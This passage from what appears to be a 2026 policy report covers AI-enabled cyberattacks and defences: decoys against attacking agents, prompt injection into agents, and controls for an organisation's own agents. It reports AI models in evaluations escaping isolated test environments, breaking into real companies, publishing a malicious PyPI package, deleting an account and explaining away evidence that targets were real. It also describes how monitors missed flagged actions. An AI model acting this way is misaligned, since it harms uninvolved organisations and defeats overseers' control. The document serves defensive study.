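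Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but said the demonstration it saw had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too. The government has not published its reasons, so this account is Anthropic's alone. Anthropic had restored access by 1 July, with Mythos 5 going first to a set of American organisations.

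OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly cleared a broad release on 8 July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report, says officials had begun choosing which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

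The first argument for a government role is that a developer that earns money from releasing a model is a poor final judge of its safety. Another is that security agencies may know of threats they can't share. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the June order the basis for a workable system but regrets that it isn't mandatory. Even critics accept part of the case for a government role. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law.

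They object to how the administration has done it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "arbitrary" and suggests that the government's feud with Anthropic had more to do with the order than the model did. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions that leave companies uncertain. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing would matter to British sector bodies, which rely on AISI's tests.

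The controls may also fail to restrict attackers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could slow American firms and help their Chinese rivals, who make many of the leading open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

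The interventions of 2026 gave defenders very little extra time compared with the open-weight lag. GPT-5.6 was in limited release for 12 days, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for about 19. Few organisations could have fixed much in that time, and the June order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders. A power to delay a dangerous release still seems justified, but it should come with published criteria, written reasons, a right of appeal and an exemption for defenders who already depend on the model.

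A sector body that uses one company's model to scan its members' software should plan for suddenly losing access to that model. It could keep an account with a second supplier and test an open-weight model on the same scans. The open-weight model will probably find fewer vulnerabilities, but no company or government can switch off a copy that the sector body runs itself.

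## Detecting, misleading and blocking AI attackers on a network

Attackers with a capable model still have to use it on somebody's network, where the owner can watch for them. Current agents are noisier than a careful human intruder, so they are easier to notice. But they also leave the defender less time to respond. The PaperCut agents took control of one American high school's network in seven minutes.

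### What gives agents away

Agents tend to try everything, work at machine speed and carry on after they fail, and all of this shows up in logs. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from a test of Artex, the freely available attack framework. In 133 seconds, Artex sent 31,409 requests (about 236 a second) to an upload page that didn't exist, and every one returned an error.

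CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the agency has responded to many incidents involving these frameworks at American government bodies and infrastructure operators. According to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026), the alert gives no technical signatures. It recommends watching for bursts of high-volume activity, attempts to switch off security tools, and outgoing connections that a system doesn't normally make. The last two signs would also expose an intruder who generates little activity.

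According to Martin, the NCSC has warned that later frameworks may be quieter. An attacker can already tell an agent to slow down or spread its requests over many addresses. But an attack that needs 5,000 requests takes 25 seconds at 200 a second and three and a half days at one a minute, so forcing attackers to be quiet would give defenders back some of the time they have lost.

An agent that finds an easy way in doesn't need to make many requests or cause many errors. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested a small language model against a mock records service that leaked a real key. In two sessions, the model found the key and exported the records with six requests in about a minute. An alarm that triggers only after hundreds of errors would have missed the attack.

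### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a bank's network records a million events a day, ten of which belong to an intruder. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest raises about 1,009 alarms, and about 1,000 of them are false. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

Catching the tenth event would barely change this. Reducing false alarms matters far more, and one way to do that is to raise an alarm only when two signs appear together. If each sign wrongly flags 0.1% of events, independently of the other, both will flag the same harmless event about once a day. They would still catch about eight of the ten real events, so almost nine in ten alarms would be real.

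In practice, signs of an attack are rarely independent. A harmless nightly backup, for example, runs at machine speed and also moves an unusual amount of data. Ordinary faults can look like an attack too. In Roh and colleagues' experiment, a website with broken links produced so many errors that the system twice marked a harmless visitor as suspect.

A decoy password raises few false alarms because no honest user has a reason to try it. If staff set it off by mistake twice a year and one intruder a year uses it, somebody has to read three alarms a year, and one of them is real. The bank's detector would produce about 368,000 a year. But the decoy misses every intruder who never finds it or doesn't try it.

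### Moving an attacker to a copy

Security staff have used decoys for more than twenty years. They call a fake system a honeypot and a fake password or key a honeytoken. Roh and colleagues combined both with the older idea of moving the attacker to a copy of the real system.

Before the attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code, listed up to ten places an attacker was likely to target, and planned fake pages and keys to put around them. A router, a program that directs each visitor's traffic, then watched for anyone who touched a decoy or sent a recognisable attack to one of the listed places. From then on, it sent all that visitor's new requests to an isolated copy of the application containing a fake secret. The copy's deceptive answers came two to four seconds late to waste the attacker's time.

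The researchers tested this against Opus 4.8 and against Artex running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attackers did not know which flaw each application had. The table shows how many real applications they compromised. The last column shows the results with stricter router rules and a language model that invents new decoys during the attack.

| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Planned decoys and copy | With live model and stricter rules |
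|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| Artex, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Artex, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

These are large effects for a plan that cost about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. The zeros are slightly uncertain because only 31 of the 40 Artex runs with planned decoys were valid, and each task was run only once per setting. In the two Artex tests with planned decoys, Artex still carried out successful attacks in 26 of 60 tasks, but on the copy.

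Roh and colleagues did not test blocking the visitors that the router caught. Blocking might have protected the real applications just as well, with no copy to maintain. A copy probably has one advantage over blocking, because an attacker diverted to it may believe the attack succeeded and not know to come back from another address.

The PaperCut campaign would have been a harder test. Roh and colleagues' attackers had to explore each application, and Artex could typically be recognised by its sixth request. The PaperCut agents had rehearsed on their own server, so their first requests to a school could already carry a working exploit, which the router would have had to recognise immediately. The school would also have needed the print server's source code, which only its maker has, to plan the decoys in the same way.

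Decoys inside the network would have suited that case better. The agents collected credentials from 280 servers, and a fake administrator password among them would probably have raised an alarm as soon as an agent tried it elsewhere. A school technician can plant a fake password in a few minutes. It should be somewhere an intruder will look anyway, and the alarm should go to someone's phone.

### What decoys add to ordinary security

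In both sessions where Ghifiardi's model exported the records, it ignored the decoys that were also available. He then ran 60 sessions with a different small model, Qwen 3.5 with four billion parameters. It stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none of the 20 with the leak closed. In the remaining 20, he replaced the leaked key with a fake one. The model stole no records in those sessions, but in 19 of them it used the fake key and the system cut it off.

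The decoy therefore added detection but no further prevention. This fits the general advice to close obvious openings first, though the test covered only one flaw, and Ghifiardi told the model where to look. On a real network, an intruder blocked at one opening tries others, so cutting it off early may prevent a break-in, an effect this experiment could not show.

Where decoys are placed seems to matter a great deal. Roh and colleagues cite a system called AgentTrap that placed decoys beside the vulnerable page but left the page itself open. Attacks still succeeded 79.2% of the time, down from 95.8%.

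### Whether newer models still take the bait

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of fixed decoy and planted text on six recent models. On average, these influenced fewer than a fifth of an agent's first 20 steps, because the models detected inconsistencies and returned to the real target. The researchers then trained a small model to generate matching files and records as the attacker explored. These adaptive decoys absorbed 49.9% of the actions taken by four attacking models. None of the 60 combinations of attacker and flaw led to a real break-in, even with three attempts each.

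Fixed decoys did poorly in Wang and colleagues' study because they had to hold an agent's attention over many steps. They did well in Roh and colleagues' study because the router could detect an agent after it touched a decoy once, even if the agent soon realised its mistake.

Stronger models appear harder to fool with planted secrets. Artex reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in five of those runs the same report called something else a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The comparison is rough because Roh and colleagues recorded the two attackers' answers differently, but it suggests that planted secrets will fool fewer attackers as they move to better models.

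Attackers can also tell their agents how to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that correctly identified common open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed their typical features, and in 19% without the list. A sector body that gives 400 schools the same fake server should expect attackers to learn what it looks like. Fake passwords are easier to vary and have fewer recognisable features.

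### Planted text

Some decoys contain text written for a language model, such as a note in a fake file saying that the task is finished. These decoys exploit a weakness that *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls "instruction boundary collapse". The same weakness lets an outsider hijack a school's AI office assistant by email.

In late 2024, separate teams used planted text to make attacking agents reveal themselves or sabotage their own work. Developers have since trained models to resist such text, mainly to protect honest users. As this training improves, it makes a school's assistant safer but also makes planted text less effective against attackers, so a sector body shouldn't base a long-term plan on this defence.

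Some versions lead the agent to compromise the attacker's own machine, which Pasquini and colleagues regard as a form of hacking back. Using them would be reckless for a sector body, because the machine may be somebody else's server that the attacker has taken over.

Pasquini and colleagues' own method identifies the model behind a visitor without using hidden instructions. Before handing over fake credentials, their fake services require information such as the name of the visitor's model or a written record of the change the visitor wants to make. If the visitor gave a usable model name, the researchers accepted it. Otherwise, they compared the visitor's writing with samples from known models, which differ in style. Together, the two steps identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate test with four candidates, the researchers identified the harness running the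 model in 92% of runs. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still helped to identify them.

This could help a sector body see that attacks on six hospitals probably came from the same setup. It could also give an AI company a reason to search its own records for the attacker. It doesn't stop an intrusion, and it can't identify a model that isn't on the list.

### What can run without approval

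An analyst can't check 1,009 alarms a day, but an AI agent can collect the logs around each one, look up who owns the account and dismiss the obvious mistakes. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones, about 59 would remain, 15% of them true. Checking those by hand would take ten hours instead of 168. These error rates are made up for illustration, so a buyer should measure the agent's real ones by running it on a month of past alarms already known to be true or false.

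Stopping the intruder is riskier because the defence then acts on live systems. In Ghifiardi's test on Google's cloud service, the system revoked the attacker's access in response to a decoy login, even though the attacker held a valid key. It first refused the attacker within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. All 100 requests from a separate, honest user succeeded.

That response and Roh and colleagues' router both used fixed rules and no AI. A version of the router with a live language model cost nearly $2 more per attack and showed no statistically significant improvement. For now, AI seems more useful for planning decoys and rules before an attack, when someone can check its work, than for choosing responses during one.

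Whether to act automatically depends on the likely cost of a mistake. Suppose isolating a bank clerk's computer costs £1,000 in lost work and stops an intrusion that would cost £50,000. Isolation is worthwhile if more than 2% of alarms are true. The decoy password's alarms are well above that threshold, and the ordinary detector's are not. If the machine is a payments server that costs £20,000 to isolate, the threshold is 40%, and too few of even the decoy's alarms are true to justify isolating it automatically.

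According to Martin, the NCSC suggests judging an automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these criteria to common actions.

| Action | Consequence of a mistake | Without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and summarise alarms | Staff see a real alarm late | Yes, if the originals remain |
| Block one user for 15 minutes after they use a decoy | Brief loss of access | Yes |
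| Disable an ordinary account or isolate a laptop | One person can't work until somebody reverses it | Yes, on strong evidence |
| Disable an administrator's account | Staff may be unable to fix the problem | Only with a tested spare account |
| Isolate a server | Everybody who relies on it loses it | Only servers the owner has listed in advance |
| Change firewall rules or install a patch | Unpredictable, and sometimes hard to undo | No |

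Whether a rule should disconnect a machine without human approval can depend on the day and time. On a Saturday, nobody is at a school to approve disconnecting its print server, but the school loses almost nothing if a rule does it automatically, because nobody is printing.

### Chismon's argument and the replies

In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Chismon (2026), the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. The first of his two reasons is that attackers know when they have succeeded, because the exploit works or the malware makes contact, and automated tools do well with such clear signals. Defenders often can't tell whether an action made them safer.

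The second part is that an attacker loses very little when an attempt fails, while a defender's failed patch can take down the VPN. If one action in 100 goes wrong, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts wastes ten of them, but a defender who makes 1,000 changes causes ten outages. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, except that they can't reprimand an attacker.

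The opposing case is that defenders know their own networks and can prepare before an attack. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate responses. It also describes groundwork that organisations can do now to keep a defender's advantage. Since the NCSC took part in both, the disagreement is largely about how soon defenders can rely on such systems.

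The decoy experiments weaken both parts of Chismon's argument, at least for some tasks. Contact with a decoy is about as clear a signal as a working exploit, and mistakenly blocking one user for 15 minutes does little harm. Decoys also make the attacker's signal less reliable, as when Artex reported fake secrets as real. Roh and colleagues' defender could mislead the attacker this way because it had read the source code and the attacker hadn't.

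Many defenders lack that advantage. For example, a school that has forgotten about its print server knows less about it than an agent that scanned it this morning. Chismon's argument also remains strong for patches and firewall rules, the changes that would close the security hole. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, supports him. It found that researchers had built agents that can act, but had not yet put firm limits on their authority or made their behaviour auditable.

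### Cyber Shield

Britain is nevertheless planning to use such agents on a national scale. The NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology are developing Cyber Shield, which the government first announced in April 2026. Under the plan, "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents contain intrusions and repair the damage, within limits that the network's owner or a regulator sets.

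According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the NCSC thinks Cyber Shield will need agents that are reliable enough to change live systems and can share what they learn between organisations. It must also scan important British networks for exposed systems and block malicious internet domains nationally. The first users will be government departments and critical sectors, with commercial versions later. Futurescot notes that some of the capabilities still need research.

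In September Martin reported that the NCSC considered safe autonomous action an unsolved problem and would soon publish a research agenda on it. The agency told organisations not to wait for Cyber Shield. Scanning and domain blocking will probably arrive first, since neither requires an agent to alter somebody's server. A sector body planning for 2027 can hope for better warnings from the system but should not count on automatic repairs.

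Practitioners quoted by Computer Weekly doubt that old equipment can support defence at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked who would deal with everything the scanners find. Dealing with those findings may be the hardest part, since so few of the flaws from Project Glasswing have been fixed.

### How automated defence fails

Automatic blocking can shut out legitimate users. Ghifiardi warns that users often share one internet address, so a rule that blocks the address could cut off a whole school because of one computer. An intruder could also deliberately use a decoy to trigger the block. Capping the number of blocks per hour, making blocks expire automatically and exempting certain systems from the rule would limit the damage.

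Diversion can fail less visibly. Roh and colleagues' router never returns a visitor to the real site, so a parent mistaken for an attacker could report a child's absence to a copy of the site that nobody reads. The router made no such mistake in 117 checks with an automated visitor, but that visitor only followed links and never logged in or filled in a form.

An intruder can try to deceive defensive agents too. The intruder chooses many of the file names, usernames and web requests that end up in logs. If one of them looks like an instruction to ignore the alarm, a triage agent reading the logs may obey it. The agent should therefore not be able to delete logs or close alarms raised by decoys.

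Legitimate agents can also set off decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a fake one it found, and lost its access. If an organisation's own agents did this once a month, the decoy password from the earlier example would raise 15 alarms a year instead of three, and only one would be real. The organisation could still check that many, but the false alarms are a reason to prefer short blocks over permanent ones.

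The most common failure may be that nobody responds to an alarm. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports the agency's push for speed, but even a perfect alarm is useless if it is emailed to a technician who is on holiday. A sector body can test this by using a member school's decoy password on a Saturday night, with the head's permission, and timing how long someone takes to disconnect the machine. If nobody does so until Monday, the school needs either an outside monitoring service or a rule that disconnects the machine automatically.

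## Containing the AI agents an organisation runs itself

A sector's own members run some of the AI agents on its networks. One is the school's office assistant, which an outsider could hijack by email. It has a web browser and a login for the pupil database, which is much of the access an intruder would want. It could also break into a system by mistake while pursuing a task its owner set.

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued joint guidance on these risks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a company that, for convenience, lets its purchasing agent have broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access and can approve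 payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent's normal activity. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

The best-documented mistakes happened at AI companies. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a zero-day and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found, and a later search found a fourth. Martin reported that models from Meta and Google also reached real systems that summer.

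All four of Anthropic's cases arose in exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. But the test machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

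| Model | What else went wrong | What the model did | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outsider's machine, collected credentials and read one person's details | Less worrying, because it tried to give up eight times |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Downloaded the company's user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account | Reckless: it recognised a real company but never checked whether it had permission |
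| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's system | Biased in reading the evidence, though it stopped once it recognised a real company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials in the exercise led to the open internet | Published a malicious program, then used stolen credentials to open a security company's database | Most worrying: reckless, and it explained away strong evidence that the systems were real |

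To publish its program on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, Mythos 5 needed an email address. It looked for a phone number to open an email account, tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one, and finally found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the program within the hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing on the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly made that judgement only about 1% of the time during the attack.

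In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. It had been encouraged when the research model decided to stop, but when it replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. McKerchar, a security executive at Sophos, had argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that familiar security fundamentals still determine the outcome. He is mostly right for an organisation that buys its agents, because it can't retrain the model but can control what the model can reach.

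Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything, but its own simulations give some reason for doubt. It gave models software and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic made these tasks impossible on purpose, but an organisation can do the same by accident, for example by asking an agent to update a system whose password has expired.

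### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the sequence from the company's own report:

1. In June an engineer downloaded a doctored developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his job and colleagues.
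2. In September a fake company interviewed another engineer several times and asked him to download a coding test, which contained malware.
3. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets.
4. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had drained five wallets of one currency, and they then moved on to others.

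The AI tool contributed only to the third step, the move from one engineer's computer to two more valuable targets. The other steps relied on deception, malware and stolen credentials, none of which needs AI. Makhana Mornings' *Binance incident report* (2026) notes that Binance's preliminary account does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

The attackers might have completed that step without the tool, since intruders moved between machines long before such tools existed. Constantin doesn't explain whether they fed the tool hidden instructions or used it as the engineer would have. A bank should plan for both, and assume that whoever controls an employee's laptop also controls every AI tool the employee can use.

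### Controls, and the cases they would have changed

Anthropic believes an isolated test network would have prevented all four of its incidents. Someone should check the isolation before each test by trying to reach an outside address from every machine, including the targets, since the research model got out through the machines it was attacking. Isolation failed in OpenAI's case, so tests of strong models need a second barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends asking the model to try to escape before the test, under close supervision and ideally inside another isolated environment.

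Agents in everyday use need some connections, so the owner can block all outgoing traffic except to a short list of addresses, such as the email server and the pupil database. Blocking PyPI would have kept Mythos 5 from publishing its program. A software firm whose developers depend on PyPI can keep an internal copy of the packages and let agents download only from that copy. The server holding that copy also needs protection, because in Anthropic's simplified reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack, the way out was an internal package server.

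Short-lived credentials expire when a job ends, so a thief has less time to use them. If the Binance attackers took the credentials on 20 October, a one-day limit would have made them useless long before the theft. But attackers who still controlled the developers' computers could have stolen the replacements, so expiry would probably have helped only if each renewal also required a physical key. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance withdrew the affected engineers' credentials and rebuilt its systems afterwards.

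Minimal permissions would have limited the damage in the Mythos 5 case. The model entered a security company whose scanner installed unknown programs to check them for malware. The scanner held credentials that let the model reach the company's database. If those credentials had only allowed the scanner to submit results, stealing them would have gained the model very little. At Binance, denying the AI tool authority over other developers' systems might have prevented the third step.

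An agent with a separate identity has its own keys and doesn't borrow an employee's login. The Five Eyes agencies also want a register of approved agents, with access refused to any others. These measures would probably not have prevented any of these cases, but separate identities could have made the Binance attack easier to notice, because an AI tool acting on a wallet developer's system looks odder in a log than a colleague doing so. Separate identities also let staff disable one agent without locking anyone else out.

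Human approval suits actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing, deleting and paying. The Australian Signals Directorate insists that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, choose which actions need approval. Mythos 5 published three versions of its program, so requiring approval to publish would have meant at most three requests for a person to review. Requiring approval to delete would have saved the account that Opus 4.7 deleted, but would not have stopped the model from reading the company's data. Binance could have required a second person, using a separate device, to approve unusually large transfers. This ordinary banking control might have saved more money than any control on the AI tool.

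Complete logs, which the agent must not be able to change, let an owner find out what happened and whom to warn. When Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the first three cases, the two it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic's own first search of the records also missed the fourth case. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so even an hourly check for unexpected outside addresses could have cut some of them short.

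A stop control would have mattered most in the Opus 4.6 case, where the model tried to quit but the command failed. Staff need to be able to end the agent's processes, cancel its credentials and cut its connections, and to do the same for any other agents it has started. They can test this by giving the agent a long, harmless task, using the stop control partway through, and timing how long all activity takes to stop. A time limit is a useful backup for nights and weekends.

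### What is new compared with an administrator's account

Most of these controls already apply to administrators' accounts, which should also have limited permissions, expiring access and good logs. Under the guidance, an organisation should have least privilege, temporary credentials and rehearsed incident plans in place before it installs any agent. The guidance also recommends managing agents within existing security arrangements. A school that manages its administrator accounts properly therefore already has much of what it needs.

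The main difference is that an agent may treat anything it reads as an instruction. In another of the guidance's examples, someone outside the IT team asks an agent that installs patches to update every computer and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. The system should check both the requester's and the agent's permissions for each request. An assistant that reads email from strangers should also need approval before sending pupil records anywhere.

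Rules written into an agent's instructions are also less reliable than they would be for an employee. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. Unlike a firewall rule, an instruction can lose its effect as the agent keeps working, but instructions are still worth writing. Anthropic now advises phrasing them as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet may be false.

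An agent also needs a permitted way to give up. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had broken. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. This requires only one sentence and a working command to end the task, so it is probably the easiest AI-specific control to add.

Supervisors should judge an agent by its actions before they read its explanation. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and about half when the reasoning was removed.

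### Costs and limits

Containment takes time away from other work. After the July incidents Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted some higher-risk training for several weeks. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. A school loses less time, for example when a technician has to set up a new connection for an agent. The Five Eyes guidance contains more than 100 recommendations and doesn't rank them, so a small organisation can't simply work through the list. It would do better to block outgoing traffic and remove permissions first, because neither needs daily attention. It could also decide that a task isn't worth giving to an agent, or isn't worth doing at all, which the guidance suggests considering.

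If people have to approve too many actions, they are likely to approve them without reading them, which makes the approvals useless. The Mythos 5 run contained about 1,900 actions, and checking each for 30 seconds would have taken a person about 16 hours. Anthropic had a related problem when its automatic monitors flagged flawed training environments. Some human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An organisation can test its staff by mixing a few plainly wrong requests in with the real ones and counting how many they approve.

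Software can screen requests before they reach a person, but not reliably. Anthropic tested Claude Code's automatic check on the three main incidents. The check would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three.

Testing an agent before use can also make it seem safer than it is. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched, or about one in 23,500, the agent entered real systems. If every run carried the same risk, a trial of 1,000 runs would have only a 4% chance of revealing the problem. Tests that try to provoke bad behaviour reveal more, but the model may notice that they are artificial. Across 150 runs of a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos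 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, so these results don't show how often the models would do the same to a real company.

An organisation can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the barriers separately from the model. A technician can log in with the agent's credentials and try to open the payroll system, delete a log and connect to an unapproved address. If any attempt succeeds, the agent has access it shouldn't have, however well it behaved in the trial.

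## Organising and paying for the response across a sector

A school can take away its own agent's permissions without asking anyone, but it can't easily find out that the company managing its computers also manages those of 150 other schools, and it can't make that company improve. Sector bodies have to do this work. How much they can do depends on their money, their legal powers and the state of their members.

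### What members can only do together

Warnings help most in the first hours of an attack. In the PaperCut campaign, a warning sent an hour into the mass attack would have been too late for 78 organisations, but it could have protected roughly 300 others if someone at each had read it and switched off the print server. To send such a warning, a sector body needs a victim willing to report quickly, a list of members that run the product and a phone number for each. An email to 400 school offices would probably reach few technicians before the agents attacked their servers.

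To find common suppliers, the sector body can ask every member which companies have administrator access to its systems. The combined answers show where a single break-in would do the most damage. If 150 schools name the same company, the sector body can negotiate with it on behalf of them all, with far more influence than any school has alone.

Joint exercises reveal shortages that organisations miss when they practise separately. If 50 hospitals all plan to call the same incident response firm, and the firm can handle five cases at once, each hospital's own exercise will go well. In a real attack on all of them, 45 would have to wait. ENISA wants governments to test how they would cope with many simultaneous incidents, to arrange extra capacity and to decide in advance who gets help first.

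Small members can also buy services together. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes about five people. If each analyst costs $100,000 a year, a school would pay $500,000 a year for its own team, while 400 schools sharing a team of 20 would pay $5,000 each.

Deadlines are harder, because members that spend money to meet one want to know that the others will meet it too. A trade association can publish a deadline but can do little to a member that ignores it, whereas a regulator can demand evidence of compliance and impose penalties.

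### The European Central Bank's letter

Finance has the strongest regulators, and they acted early. On 7 July 2026, Claudia Buch, chair of the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the chief executives of the large euro-area banks that the ECB supervises directly. The ECB's 2026 stress test included 110 of these banks. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan with specific measures, resources, responsibilities and dates.

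For the short term, Buch asked for faster patching, better monitoring, checks on suppliers and priority for systems that face the internet. The longer-term measures include replacing unsupported technology, dividing up networks and rehearsing recovery. Most of these measures are baseline practice. She writes that AI greatly increases the speed and scale of existing risks rather than introducing entirely new ones. She also told banks to fix the weaknesses that earlier inspections and a 2024 stress test had found, which suggests the ECB was as worried about those weaknesses as about new attackers.

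The letter relies on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT security in finance, so the ECB did not have to wait for new legislation. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) calls the letter "a material escalation of supervisory expectations".

The ECB also gave banks more time by moving its annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, and it offered to consider other changes case by case. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a trade body, wanted the ECB to cancel the questionnaire and delay both on-site inspections and the simulated attacks that DORA requires, because all of them take up the same specialists' time. Postponing a questionnaire seems harmless, but simulated attacks are among the few ways to learn whether the fixes work, so postponing them is riskier.

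Three weeks after the deadline, Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and given nearly three-quarters poor scores. The scores are more worrying than the 92%, because a close inspection will find something wrong at almost any bank. Banking has more money and closer supervision than any other sector, and it still has a lot left to fix.

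Buch said on 7 December that the ECB was assessing the plans and would share its findings with the banks (EconoTimes, *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks*, 2026). The ECB's *Priorities & risks* for 2027 to 2029 says that banks with serious unresolved shortcomings will have to step up their efforts to fix them. A bank can write a good plan without changing anything on its network, so a better measure of progress is whether banks patch faster and expose fewer systems in 2027.

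### Organisations with old systems and few staff

Most organisations lack the security department and the supervisor that a bank has. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe them as "trailing-edge organizations" that depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to patch. Murphy and Stone argue that many of them have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Spending little on security could therefore be a reasonable gamble.

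AI makes this worse by lowering the cost of attacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack on a school has a 3% chance of earning $50,000, or $1,500 on average. Attackers would lose money on average if the work took a skilled person a week and cost $3,000, but if an agent could do it for $200, every such school would be worth attacking. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let less skilled people attack and to make attackers harder to identify. They expect exploits to arrive sooner, so organisations that only catch up with the best defenders of 2025 will still be too slow.

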